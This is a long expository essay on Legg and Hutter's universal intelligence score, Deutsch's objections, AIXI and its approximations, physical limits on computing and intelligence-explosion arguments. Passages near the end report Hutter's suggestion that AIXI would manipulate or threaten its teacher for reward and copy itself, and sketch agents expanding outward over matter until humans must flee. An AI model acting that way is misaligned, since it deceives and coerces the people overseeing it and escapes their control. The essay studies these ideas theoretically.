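In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch began with hardware, arguing that the brain is a universal computer in Turing's sense, so it can run any program, subject only to limits of speed and memory. He said people can overcome those limits, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

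The other half of Deutsch's argument is that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If Rees means that brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If he means that no extra hardware would help, he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation people could grasp, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

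Deutsch's argument concerns what an agent could eventually understand, whereas Υ measures how well it performs. Every ordinary computer can run the same programs, given enough time and memory, but Υ scores whichever program is running. The same laptop could run the random agent from the earlier example, the generalist, or something much better than either. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects that Deutsch confuses universality in theory with performance in practice, since no physical system has the unlimited time and memory that universality assumes.

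Two agents that can both eventually discover every pattern have the same range in Deutsch's sense, but the one that learns from fewer observations has a higher Υ.

Deutsch might answer that people could close any such gap by using better tools. Υ strengthens this answer because it sets no time limit on each action. A person who never died and never ran out of paper could carry out any program by hand, including one far better than any human strategy, and would then get that program's score. This is hopeless in practice, because a person working at one step per second would need about 32 years to do what a computer performing a billion simple steps per second does in one second.

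Even without that difficulty, anybody who could follow the instructions would get the same score, so the score would tell us little about the person. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The participant argues that if anything understands, it is the man and his rules together. Patel doubts that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains so easily. Hutter expects that if a person's brain kept gaining artificial parts, those parts would do more and more of the work until the biological brain was no longer needed. People might then keep up with machines by largely becoming machines, which is compatible with Legg's conclusion.

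The disagreement is about software. Deutsch tentatively assumes that the ability to explain comes in a single jump, so an agent has either all of it or none. Critics in the online discussion reply that a finite brain cannot make a jump to infinity, and that limited memory restricts which theories it can hold. Another participant answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it.

Patel tested the assumption against differences between people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that nothing in their hardware prevents most of them from learning such things. He said they lack the right knowledge and the wish to acquire it, like a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want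 it enough to learn. He may be right about the cause, but the cause makes no difference to Υ. If two people with the same range can differ this much in what they achieve, two machines with that range can too, and one of them could achieve far more than any person.

Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rearranged its neurons in enough detail. If so, the whole difference between apes and people lies in the program, and it is hard to see why the human program should be the best one possible. Deutsch's argument counts against the claim that people could never understand a superintelligence, whatever help they had, but Legg's argument does not depend on that claim.

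### From the definition to a continuum

Many later writers took up Legg and Hutter's informal definition without the formula. In 2012, for example, Muehlhauser and Salamon credited Legg and Hutter with finding that definitions across the cognitive sciences converge on it, and suggested calling the concept "optimization power". They wanted a concept that left out consciousness, and pointed to chess programs as machines that pursue a goal without being conscious. "Converge" is too strong, since not every definition in Legg and Hutter's collection agrees. The informal definition also has neither weights nor a maximum, so nobody can use it alone to work out how far intelligence could exceed the human level.

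Genewein and colleagues returned to the formal theory in 2026. They place median-human AGI on a continuum, with artificial superintelligence much higher up and AIXI, which they call "Universal AI", at the end. Real systems can approach this endpoint but never reach it.

The first two levels, AGI and superintelligence, are not sharply separated. Current systems already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI would be superhuman at those and only roughly human at the rest. A system at the level of human experts in every field would fall between AGI and superintelligence. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, excel in only one domain, so they do not count as superintelligent.

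To judge whether a system is superintelligent, Genewein and colleagues compare it with the best result the group of experts could achieve, whether through one member or many working together. This high standard avoids having to decide whether millions of copies of an AI are one system or many. Without the 2010 limit on their technology, the experts could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. Deutsch's pencil and paper create the same difficulty for a human score.

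They also considered a stricter definition, on which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it barely changes its performance. They rejected it partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete, even though people would still have to direct the system towards results they found useful.

Genewein and colleagues say that their use of Legg and Hutter's score is "not literal" because they use it to study a theoretical question, namely what happens as intelligence is judged on larger and larger classes of tasks. A specialized system such as a large language model may outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark, but as the set of tasks grows, AIXI must eventually do better, provided that it has learned from the same data. They add that AIXI should be compared with a method of training models rather than with a finished model, because AIXI is itself a way of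 learning.

This use of the score doesn't require a human score, but Genewein and colleagues define the two lower levels by tasks that matter to people and the endpoint by all computable tasks. They also require a superintelligence to finish its work in perhaps a tenth of the time the experts would need, although Υ ignores time. A system that beat large groups of experts at everything people care about would probably have a higher Υ than an AGI, but nobody has proved this, and the tasks people care about are only a small part of what Υ covers.

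Legg has kept to his conclusion. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, from December 2025, he raised the question of whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible and told the presenter, Hannah Fry, "I think absolutely not."

Genewein and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that AI would level off near the human level. Their reasons resemble Legg's from 2008, but they put more emphasis on copying. With more computing power, an AI can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in memory. It can also move to better hardware and copy itself exactly, including everything it has learned. The copies can share new experiences directly, while people have to put what they know into words. A brain cannot be upgraded in any of these ways, so the gap between AI and people should widen as computers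 improve.

Deutsch could accept nearly all of this, because it concerns speed and memory. The argument also supports a claim about groups more strongly than one about individual machines. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a plateau is unlikely "at least" for AI collectives. A million copies of a median human might complete an enormous amount of work without producing any idea that one copy could not have had alone. Hutter notes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

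Digital machines may also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people can communicate only a small fraction of what goes on in their heads, which forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. Machines that exchange information much faster may never need such models and so may not develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this is enough.

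Machines face limits, but the same limits apply to brains, and none of them lies at the human level. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and some experiments cannot be sped up by thinking faster. No machine of any size can solve Turing's halting problem. Genewein and colleagues expect the point where machine intelligence stops improving to depend instead on how far computing power and the efficiency of algorithms can grow before the returns diminish.

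## AIXI as the highest possible score, and how closely computers can approach it

AIXI, the agent with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's scale, is a rule that combines learning with planning. Legg builds it from a simpler agent that already knows how its environment works and so has nothing to learn. The simpler agent considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, works out how likely each response is, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better in that environment, but the same agent may fail badly in others. Hutter made it general by replacing the known environment with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, as Solomonoff had done for prediction.

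### How AIXI chooses an action

Before its first action, AIXI weights each environment by 2^(−K), as the measure does, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program. After each round, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment assigned to the latest observation and reward.

AIXI initially gives more weight to simpler environments, but enough evidence can outweigh this advantage. Suppose that only two environments remain possible, and that each shows the result of a coin toss in every round. The first has a complexity of 3 bits and uses a fair coin. The second has a complexity of 5 bits and uses a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. Their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32. After three heads in a row, the weights are 0.0156 and 0.0132, so the fair coin is still slightly ahead. After a fourth head, they are 0.0078 and 0.0099, so AIXI now gives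 more weight to the biased coin.

AIXI never settles on a single explanation. It plans with the whole mixture, written ξ (xi):

ξ(responses) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(responses), summed over every environment ν

Here ν(responses) is the probability that environment ν gives those responses to the agent's actions. If x stands for an observation together with its reward r, the action in round t is

aₜ = the action a that maximises Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(xₜ … xₘ)

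where ξ takes account of everything that has happened so far, and m goes to infinity. In words: for each action open to you now, list every response that could follow. For each response, take the best next action, list the responses to that, and continue. Add up the rewards along each branch, multiply the total by the probability of the branch, and choose the action with the highest sum. Legg first states the equation with a discount factor on each reward.

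In the earlier example with three environments, an agent that presses left first can still reach the best possible score of 13/32. If it presses right first, it loses half the reward in "left pays", which has a weight of 1/4, so the best score it can expect is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 9/32. An AIXI limited to these three environments would therefore press left.

The simple learners that Legg ranked had to act at random now and then, or they would never have tried anything new. AIXI doesn't need random actions. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores only when the information is likely to bring in enough extra reward later, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

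### Why no agent scores higher

Imagine a lottery that picks the agent's environment, with a chance of 2^(−K) for each one. If the chances add up to less than 1, the remainder stands for no environment and no reward. Nobody tells the agent the result. Its expected reward before the draw is the sum, over all environments, of the chance of each one times the agent's expected reward there. This sum is exactly Υ, so

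Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward in the mixture ξ. Υ uses the same weights as ξ, so a one-line proof shows that AIXI also has the highest Υ.

Several agents may share the maximum score, because two actions can have exactly the same expected reward and AIXI may then take either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also proves that an agent has the maximum score if and only if it is "balanced Pareto optimal". This means that if another agent earns more in some environments, its weighted losses in the others are at least as large. Because the two properties are equivalent, balanced Pareto optimality is not a separate advantage of AIXI.

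The one-line proof requires the environments in Υ to be the same as those in AIXI's mixture, but in the usual definitions they differ. Υ contains computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. AIXI's mixture uses discounted rewards and a larger class of environments, including some that may stop responding. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain why these are included. Calculating with the mixture, even approximately, requires a list of its programs. Some programs get stuck and never produce the next response, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so they have to stay on the list. For these programs, the probabilities of the possible next responses add up to less than 1.

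One can read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. The choice of reading affects what AIXI does. Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an endless interaction counted only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one action earns a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other earns a tiny reward and then nothing for ever. Under the original definition, an agent that knows this environment takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, because this makes AIXI easier to approximate.

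Changing either AIXI or Υ to fit the other removes the mismatch, and the one-line proof then works. Legg changes AIXI, dropping the discounts and limiting it to environments with capped rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, instead change Υ, adding discounts and the larger class of environments.

Another gap in Legg's version is that it assumes a best agent exists. An environment might, for example, reward only the first press of a button, with a reward of 1 − 1/k if that press comes in round k. Waiting one more round always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no agent is best. If the whole mixture behaved this way, agents could approach Υmax but never reach it. Discounting removes this problem as long as the agent has finitely many possible actions and can receive only finitely many different responses.

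### What the maximum does not guarantee

AIXI has the highest average score, but it doesn't come first in every environment. At first, a chess program beats it at chess, because AIXI has to learn the rules from its rewards.

An agent also cannot undo some mistakes. Legg retells an example of Hutter's in which an agent must open one of two unmarked doors. One leads to "heaven", with plentiful rewards, and the other to "hell", with none, and there is no way back. AIXI can only guess which is which. An agent built to choose the right door would always reach heaven, but it would always go to hell in a second environment with the doors swapped. If the two environments have equal weight and heaven gives a reward of 1, every agent averages exactly ½ over the pair.

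Conflicts like this one are part of the reason Υmax is below 1. A simpler reason is that one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and since it has a positive weight, every agent loses that share of the possible total. Leike and Hutter add that the lowest score is above 0, because another environment always gives the maximum reward. The agent with the lowest score is a version of AIXI that minimises its expected reward. Scoring as low as possible is as difficult as scoring as high as possible, since an agent that could do one could do the other with the rewards reversed.

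Even when no mistake is permanent, learning can be slow. In another of Legg's examples, an agent faces N buttons, one of which always gives a reward of 1. With 1,024 buttons, about 10 bits are enough to identify the right one, but an agent that tries them one at a time presses about 512 wrong ones on average. In pure prediction, the number of errors grows only in proportion to the number of bits. The agent here makes more errors because each wrong press rules out only one button. No general agent can avoid this, so a high score does not imply fast learning in every environment.

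In some environments, good judgement can even get an agent killed. Legg describes a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By round 13 any sensible player answers "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who fails to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. AIXI would presumably die in this game. Υ is an average over all environments, so the sensible player can still get the higher score.

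Legg cites two optimality results in support of AIXI, besides its maximum score. One is ordinary Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent has this property when the class of environments contains all computable ones. If two agents choose differently in some situation, there is a computable environment that leads to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever after the first agent's choice and none after the second's. The second agent therefore cannot match the first in every environment. The result holds even for an agent that does nothing, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

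The other, more informative result is Hutter's proof that if some agent can learn to perform optimally throughout a class of environments, then an agent built like AIXI, but with a mixture of only that class, will learn to do so too. Legg shows that this covers many standard problem classes, including sequence prediction. It doesn't cover the class of all computable environments, because no agent can meet the condition there, as the two-doors example shows. In that class, AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own way of acting, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, and so may miss something better. How much it explores depends on the reference machine.

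### A finite table that comes close

Although AIXI is incomputable, some computer program has almost the same score. The argument starts by splitting AIXI's score into rounds:

Υmax = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …

where Rₖ is the expected reward in round k, averaged over all environments with their weights. No term is negative and the total is at most 1. However small a number ε one chooses, there must then be some round m after which all the remaining terms add up to less than ε.

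A finite table can list what AIXI does in its first m rounds for every series of responses it could meet. An agent that follows this table for m rounds and then repeats one action forever earns exactly what AIXI earns in those rounds and at least zero afterwards. Its score is therefore less than ε below the maximum. The agent is computable because a program can contain any finite table. If no agent reaches Υmax exactly, the table can instead list the actions of an agent within ε/2 of it, with m chosen so that the remaining terms add up to less than ε/2.

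Leike and Hutter use the same method to prove more generally that for every agent, computable or not, there is a computable agent whose score is as close as one likes. They compare using the table to doing well on an intelligence test by memorising AIXI's answers. In their version, m depends only on the discounting. Bringing the shortfall below a thousandth takes ten rounds if each round counts half as much as the one before, and 688 if each counts 99% as much. With capped rewards there is no such formula, since some environments give no reward before the millionth round.

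The first problem is the table's size. If the agent receives one bit of input per round, the table needs one entry for the first action, two for the second, four for the third, and 2⁹⁹ for the hundredth. It doesn't need separate entries for the agent's own past actions, because the table already determines those. A hundred rounds require 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and 688 rounds require about 10²⁰⁷. The table would be far larger for an agent that received a camera image each round, since an image contains far more than one bit.

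Finding the right entries is harder still. A ten-round table has only 1,023 entries, but with two possible actions there are 2¹⁰²³ ways to fill it in. The argument above shows that at least one of them is nearly perfect, but not which one. Finding it by AIXI's method requires knowing the mixture ξ, which in turn requires knowing which programs eventually produce a response.

### Why no program is AIXI

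Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine one uses to measure program length. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, one could build an environment that contains a copy of that program. The environment would give no reward while the agent's actions matched the copy's, and full reward in every round after they first differed.

This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI would act exactly like its copy and earn no reward in any round. Since AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, its expected reward would eventually fall below w. But acting differently would have an expected reward of at least w, because this environment matches every response so far and would give the full reward from then on. AIXI would have to act differently from its copy, which contradicts the assumption that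 they act alike. So no such program exists, and therefore no computable agent has exactly the maximum score.

If rewards after some fixed round don't count, AIXI's behaviour up to that round is a finite table, and some program contains that table. The theorem then applies to a general program that would take the number of rounds and return the best table for it.

Even an agent that only comes close to the best expected reward can be impossible to compute. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to puzzles with two actions. One action gives a reward of ½ forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and otherwise the interaction eventually ends. An agent that always stayed within 1/9 of the best expected reward would have to choose correctly every time, so it would solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

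A weaker form of approximation is possible. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of provisional answers that eventually converge on the right one, though nobody can tell when they have become accurate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". Leike and Hutter found that AIXI in its original form does not meet even this standard on some reference machines. One reason is that a program can compare two expected rewards ever more closely without finding out whether they are exactly equal. The other is the original definition's condition that the interaction continues forever. They therefore proposed a version that counts every reward received and accepts any action within a chosen ε of the best. This version is limit computable, so a computer could in principle keep improving its choice of action for as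 long as it ran.

### Approximations that computers can run

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl. It is compared only with agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program within these limits proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the proposal with the highest estimate. A program could be chosen because it overestimates its reward, so AIXItl considers only programs that provably never do so. This requires a formal logic and a way of checking proofs. Hutter shows that, under a suitably adapted ranking, AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits.

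AIXItl, however, takes on the order of t × 2^l steps for each action. If every program of up to 100 bits had one second to choose an action, running them all one after another would take about 4 × 10²² years. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and each further bit doubles the time. The result is still useful in theory because it shows that one fixed program can rival every agent of limited size and speed, although an engineer who had any of those agents would do better to run it directly.

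By 2008, researchers had made several attempts to turn the theory into practical methods. Legg called the results a "mere shadow" of the theory they came from, and in his thesis he also proved limits on how general a computable predictor can be. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first approximation of AIXI that could feasibly run on a real computer. The approximation replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts.

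The approximation replaces the mixture of all programs with an extended form of context tree weighting, which averages the predictions of a very large number of simple models. Each model predicts the next symbol from some of the most recent ones, and a shortcut lets a computer average them all quickly. The approximation also replaces the search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out a random sample of futures and spends more time on the promising ones.

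Veness and colleagues set out to discover whether AIXI could inspire practical algorithms at all. They report encouraging results on a variety of tasks that involve chance and hidden information, which is good evidence that it can. The results are weaker evidence about Υ, because an agent whose models use only a limited amount of recent history cannot represent most computable environments, and success on a handful of tasks is little evidence about the average over all such environments.

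In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still counted this agent among the more sophisticated approximations. They note that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. For example, if each round counts 99% as much as the one before, halving the lookup table's guaranteed shortfall takes 69 more rounds, which make the table about 6 × 10²⁰ times larger. Extra computing power helps a program much more if it searches efficiently. Genewein and colleagues point out that even in chess, progress came from better ways of choosing what to search, because raw search alone fails.

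Genewein and colleagues also see a less direct connection between AIXI and current AI. Training a very large model to predict internet text rewards it for finding all kinds of regularities, so they regard this training as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's universal prediction. Adding planning would give the system the same two parts as AIXI. Some recent work suggests that the predictor could supply most of the needed ability. If this is right, today's methods might go far beyond human level without meeting a fundamental barrier. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as present weaknesses. They also acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main source of modern progress. Researchers mostly noticed the resemblance afterwards, so it may explain why the methods work, but it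 is a poor guide to how close they are to Υmax.

### Physical limits on computation

Υ places no limit on an agent's time, memory or energy, but a physical machine has limited amounts of all three. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to computers of any design. The sizes of these limits, given below, follow from standard physics.

| Limit | What it restricts | Approximate size |
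|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | Energy needed to erase a bit | at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | Speed of computation | 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound | Information in a given space with a given energy | 3 × 10⁴³ bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre |
| Speed of light | Communication between parts | 30 centimetres per nanosecond |

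These numbers are enormous by the standards of present computers, but exponential growth reaches them quickly. Suppose AIXItl considers all programs of up to 200 bits, or 25 characters, and erases just one bit for each. At Landauer's minimum, a single action would use as much energy as the sun gives off in about 380,000 years. For programs of up to 100 bits, it would use only about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household might use in a few months. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but the limit on speed would still apply. Exponential growth also exhausts storage quickly. With one bit of input and one bit of output per round, the kilogram of matter in the table above could hold AIXI's actions for at most 144 rounds.

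Brute force is therefore hopeless on any hardware, except in the smallest cases. A short, fast program might still achieve a high score, and the physical limits leave plenty of room for one. Legg estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second on 25 watts, so each operation uses nearly a million times the energy that Landauer's principle requires to erase a bit. Genewein and colleagues cite Perrier (2025) for similar lower bounds on the energy that intelligence itself requires. They caution that none of the known limits makes it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as simulate a whole human brain.

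## Whether intelligence can explode when the scale has a maximum

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion without defining intelligence. Hutter agreed with most of his argument but asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody experiences it. A society of machines could become so fast and strange that outsiders would see only random noise, while the machines would notice nothing because their whole world had sped up with them. Hutter thought that defining intelligence was perhaps the only way to make progress on this question, so he turned to Υ.

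Chalmers had also listed possible obstacles to an explosion. Disasters or deliberate prevention could stop people from building the machines. Chalmers and Hutter both thought the most likely obstacle was that people would not want to build them, though neither thought this very likely. Other obstacles concern intelligence itself. Each improvement might bring a smaller return than the last, or there might be a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Hutter assumed there would be no practical obstacles and concentrated on the limit.

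Hutter's terms distinguish events that people often confuse. A computer that runs the same chess program a thousand times faster, at the same search depth, has gone through a speed explosion but makes the same moves. A rise in machine intelligence from the human level to a far higher one within a year would be an intelligence explosion, even if the machines then stopped improving. An intelligence singularity would require infinite intelligence in finite time. Hutter's default forecast is a society of software agents whose computing resources grow hyperbolically. This forecast includes a speed explosion by definition, but it leaves open whether intelligence explodes too.

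### Where the extra computing power goes

Hutter imagines a virtual world like Second Life, inhabited by software minds such as scans of human brains. He calls these minds insiders and the ordinary people watching from the physical world outsiders. What each group would notice depends on how the insiders use their computing power.

If the computer never got faster, the insiders would still have inventions, fashions, art and politics. They could copy objects with almost no effort, but they could not build a faster computer inside their world, because everything in it runs on the same hardware. Outsiders could presumably keep up with events. Hutter thinks such a society might change suddenly or collapse, but he finds an intelligence explosion implausible, even if the insiders improve their algorithms.

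He doesn't defend this claim about algorithms, and later experience counts against it. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Ten years of progress at that rate would let a fixed computer do the work of one about 59,000 times larger. Researchers found these improvements while their hardware was growing rapidly, though, so a society with fixed hardware might progress more slowly.

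Now suppose the whole virtual world runs a thousand times faster. An insider's eight-hour working day takes 29 seconds of outside time, but she cannot tell, because her clocks and thoughts have all sped up by the same factor. If she looked through a window onto the physical world, she would see people slow almost to a standstill. Hutter remarks that they would look slower but not dumber. If the speed kept rising as in Yudkowsky's four-year sum, the insiders would experience infinite time within four outside years. Each insider's Υ would stay the same, because she would respond to the same observations with the same actions.

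At first, the outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter also points out that an advanced society has good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone without the key. This supports his claim that outsiders could fail to recognise an intelligence explosion. However, a society that had become faster without becoming more intelligent could look just as noisy, so noise would not be evidence of an explosion.

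The insiders could instead use the extra power to run more minds at the old speed. Each mind would have the same resources as before, so Hutter expects individual intelligence to stay bounded. Insiders would live in a larger society with more inventions per year, and outsiders would see change speed up. Hutter allows that such a society, taken as a single organism, might undergo an intelligence explosion.

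Υ can be applied to a whole society, because anything that chooses actions counts as an agent. Suppose a million copies of a deterministic program each work through the same problem and then vote. They all choose the same action, so the society scores the same as one copy. Extra copies raise the score only if they divide up the work or try different approaches, and then combine the results into better actions.

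In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the insiders gain computing power by turning a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until they reach "computronium", the best possible computer for that amount of matter. In an outward explosion, they convert more and more matter into computers of the same quality. Outsiders would then have to compete with them for resources, and their only option would probably be to flee. The outsiders would eventually have nowhere to go, since only the speed of light limits the expansion.

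Intelligence is most likely to rise if the agents speed up but their surroundings do not. An agent then has more time to think between observations, like a chess player who gets an hour per move instead of a minute. Its surroundings would seem to it to slow down. Outsiders would see it make better decisions, which would also raise its Υ.

Hutter suspects that this benefit also has a limit, because an agent can learn only so much from a given amount of information. If someone has seen a coin land heads three times, thinking harder will not reveal whether the coin is biased. Speeding up the surroundings rather than the agent gives the agent more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

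### What the maximum rules out

Υ has a maximum, which AIXI reaches. Hutter writes that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence is what Υ measures.
2. No agent can score above Υmax.
3. An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to rise without limit.
4. So there can be no intelligence explosion.

Step 3 conflicts with Hutter's own definition of an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Such a rise is possible on a scale with a maximum if people are far enough below the top. Only an intelligence singularity requires a rise without limit.

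Step 2 is also less informative than it looks. The scale has a maximum partly because Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at 1. The more substantial claim is that no agent ranks above AIXI.

Hutter illustrates such a limit with two small worlds. In one, agents play only tic-tac-toe and try to win or at least draw. A player can find a perfect strategy using minimax, which means working backwards from the finished games and assuming that both players always choose their best move. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 possible positions, so a computer can search them all almost instantly, and simple programs can learn perfect play by playing against themselves. A computer a billion times faster would play no better, so this world can have a speed explosion but not an intelligence explosion.

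Hutter slightly overstates the case when he says that the meaning of intelligence in a tic-tac-toe world is beyond dispute. If both players are perfect, opening in the centre or in a corner leads to a draw. But if the opponent's first reply is random, the corner is better, because seven of the eight possible replies allow a forced win, compared with four of eight after a centre opening. So two strategies that are equally good against a perfect opponent can do differently against a weak one. Hutter's conclusion still holds, because for any given mix of opponents, some strategy does at least as well as every other.

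In the other world, agents play only chess. Minimax would find a perfect strategy here too, but the search is far too large to carry out. Hutter adds that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. This is plausible because chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, fewer than the number of atoms in the Earth, while Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, vastly more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. They add that this may hardly matter in practice, since programs can play extremely well using approximate methods that need much less computation.

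Chess programs can keep improving for a long time without reaching the limit. Hutter imagines a program whose score at time t equals t, so it rises steadily toward the maximum of 1. The score doesn't explode, although the same progress would grow to infinity on a different scale. Υ is more like chess than tic-tac-toe, because no computable agent reaches Υmax, but some come arbitrarily close.

The maximum rules out infinite intelligence on this scale, and therefore an intelligence singularity. It still leaves room for a large rise, and it doesn't determine how fast that rise happens. Suppose, for illustration, that people score 0.1 and the maximum is 0.9. A machine could go from 0.1 to 0.8 in a week, which most people would call an explosion, or it could take a thousand years. Hutter adds that even a tiny lead near the maximum might decide which agents survive.

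The maximum also affects what outsiders could understand. Agents close to the maximum could differ noticeably only in speed and in the information they had. If people were also fairly close to it, which Hutter thinks unlikely, they could follow events in the virtual world by replaying a recording in slow motion.

### A society of agents close to the maximum

Hutter expects the virtual world to contain many agents with different goals, all of which need computing power. Agents that want more of it will tend to get more and spread, while those with other goals die out, and computing power will soon be scarce however much there is. Hutter argues that this competition would also select for intelligence, until the society consisted of agents that approximate AIXI as closely as their resources allow. He suggests that an intelligence singularity might be such a "society of AIXIs", even though none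 of its members would have infinite intelligence.

AIXI has an exact definition, so Hutter hopes that mathematicians can study this society before it exists. He tentatively suggests that AIXI would probably trust a teacher but also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. It would probably copy itself if it expected the copies to serve its goals. Researchers had settled a few such questions by 2012, but most were still open.

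The argument depends heavily on competition. Hutter also considers worlds with a single inhabitant or a powerful government that limits individual freedom, and says intelligence would need a quite different definition there, but he then sets these worlds aside. They deserve more attention, because insiders who foresaw a permanent struggle over resources would have a strong reason to prevent it by agreement.

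Even where agents compete, the competition may not favour a high Υ. Hutter observes that bacteria are very good at surviving and reproducing but are not very intelligent. An agent in the virtual world has to succeed only in that world, whereas Υ averages over every computable environment. A narrow agent that excels at seizing processor time could therefore drive out a more general one. General ability would become the best way to win only if the competition kept presenting new kinds of problems. Rival agents that keep inventing new strategies might present such problems, but Hutter doesn't show that they would.

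A society made up literally of AIXIs also faces a technical problem. AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable, so no member could correctly model its neighbours. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have extended the theory to agents that can reason about others like themselves. Hutter's version avoids the strict form of the problem because its agents only approximate AIXI and are all computable.

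### Whether growth can keep accelerating

The maximum doesn't determine how fast intelligence could rise, so the speed has to be estimated another way. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought that superhuman machines might reduce the doubling time to a month or even a week. But this estimate extrapolates from only two past jumps, and it measures economic output rather than intelligence. Growth in Hanson's picture is also exponential within each period, so it never reaches infinity.

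In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good evidence for the growth rates an explosion requires. Many of its supporters expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as intelligence increases.

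One of Thorstad's targets is a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Intelligence, I, rises at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If people contribute a constant effort of 1, the machine adds an effort of I, and the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, then

dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)

where the constant k makes intelligence double every 18 months if people work alone. With the machine's help, intelligence starting at 1 doubles after 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold just before 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

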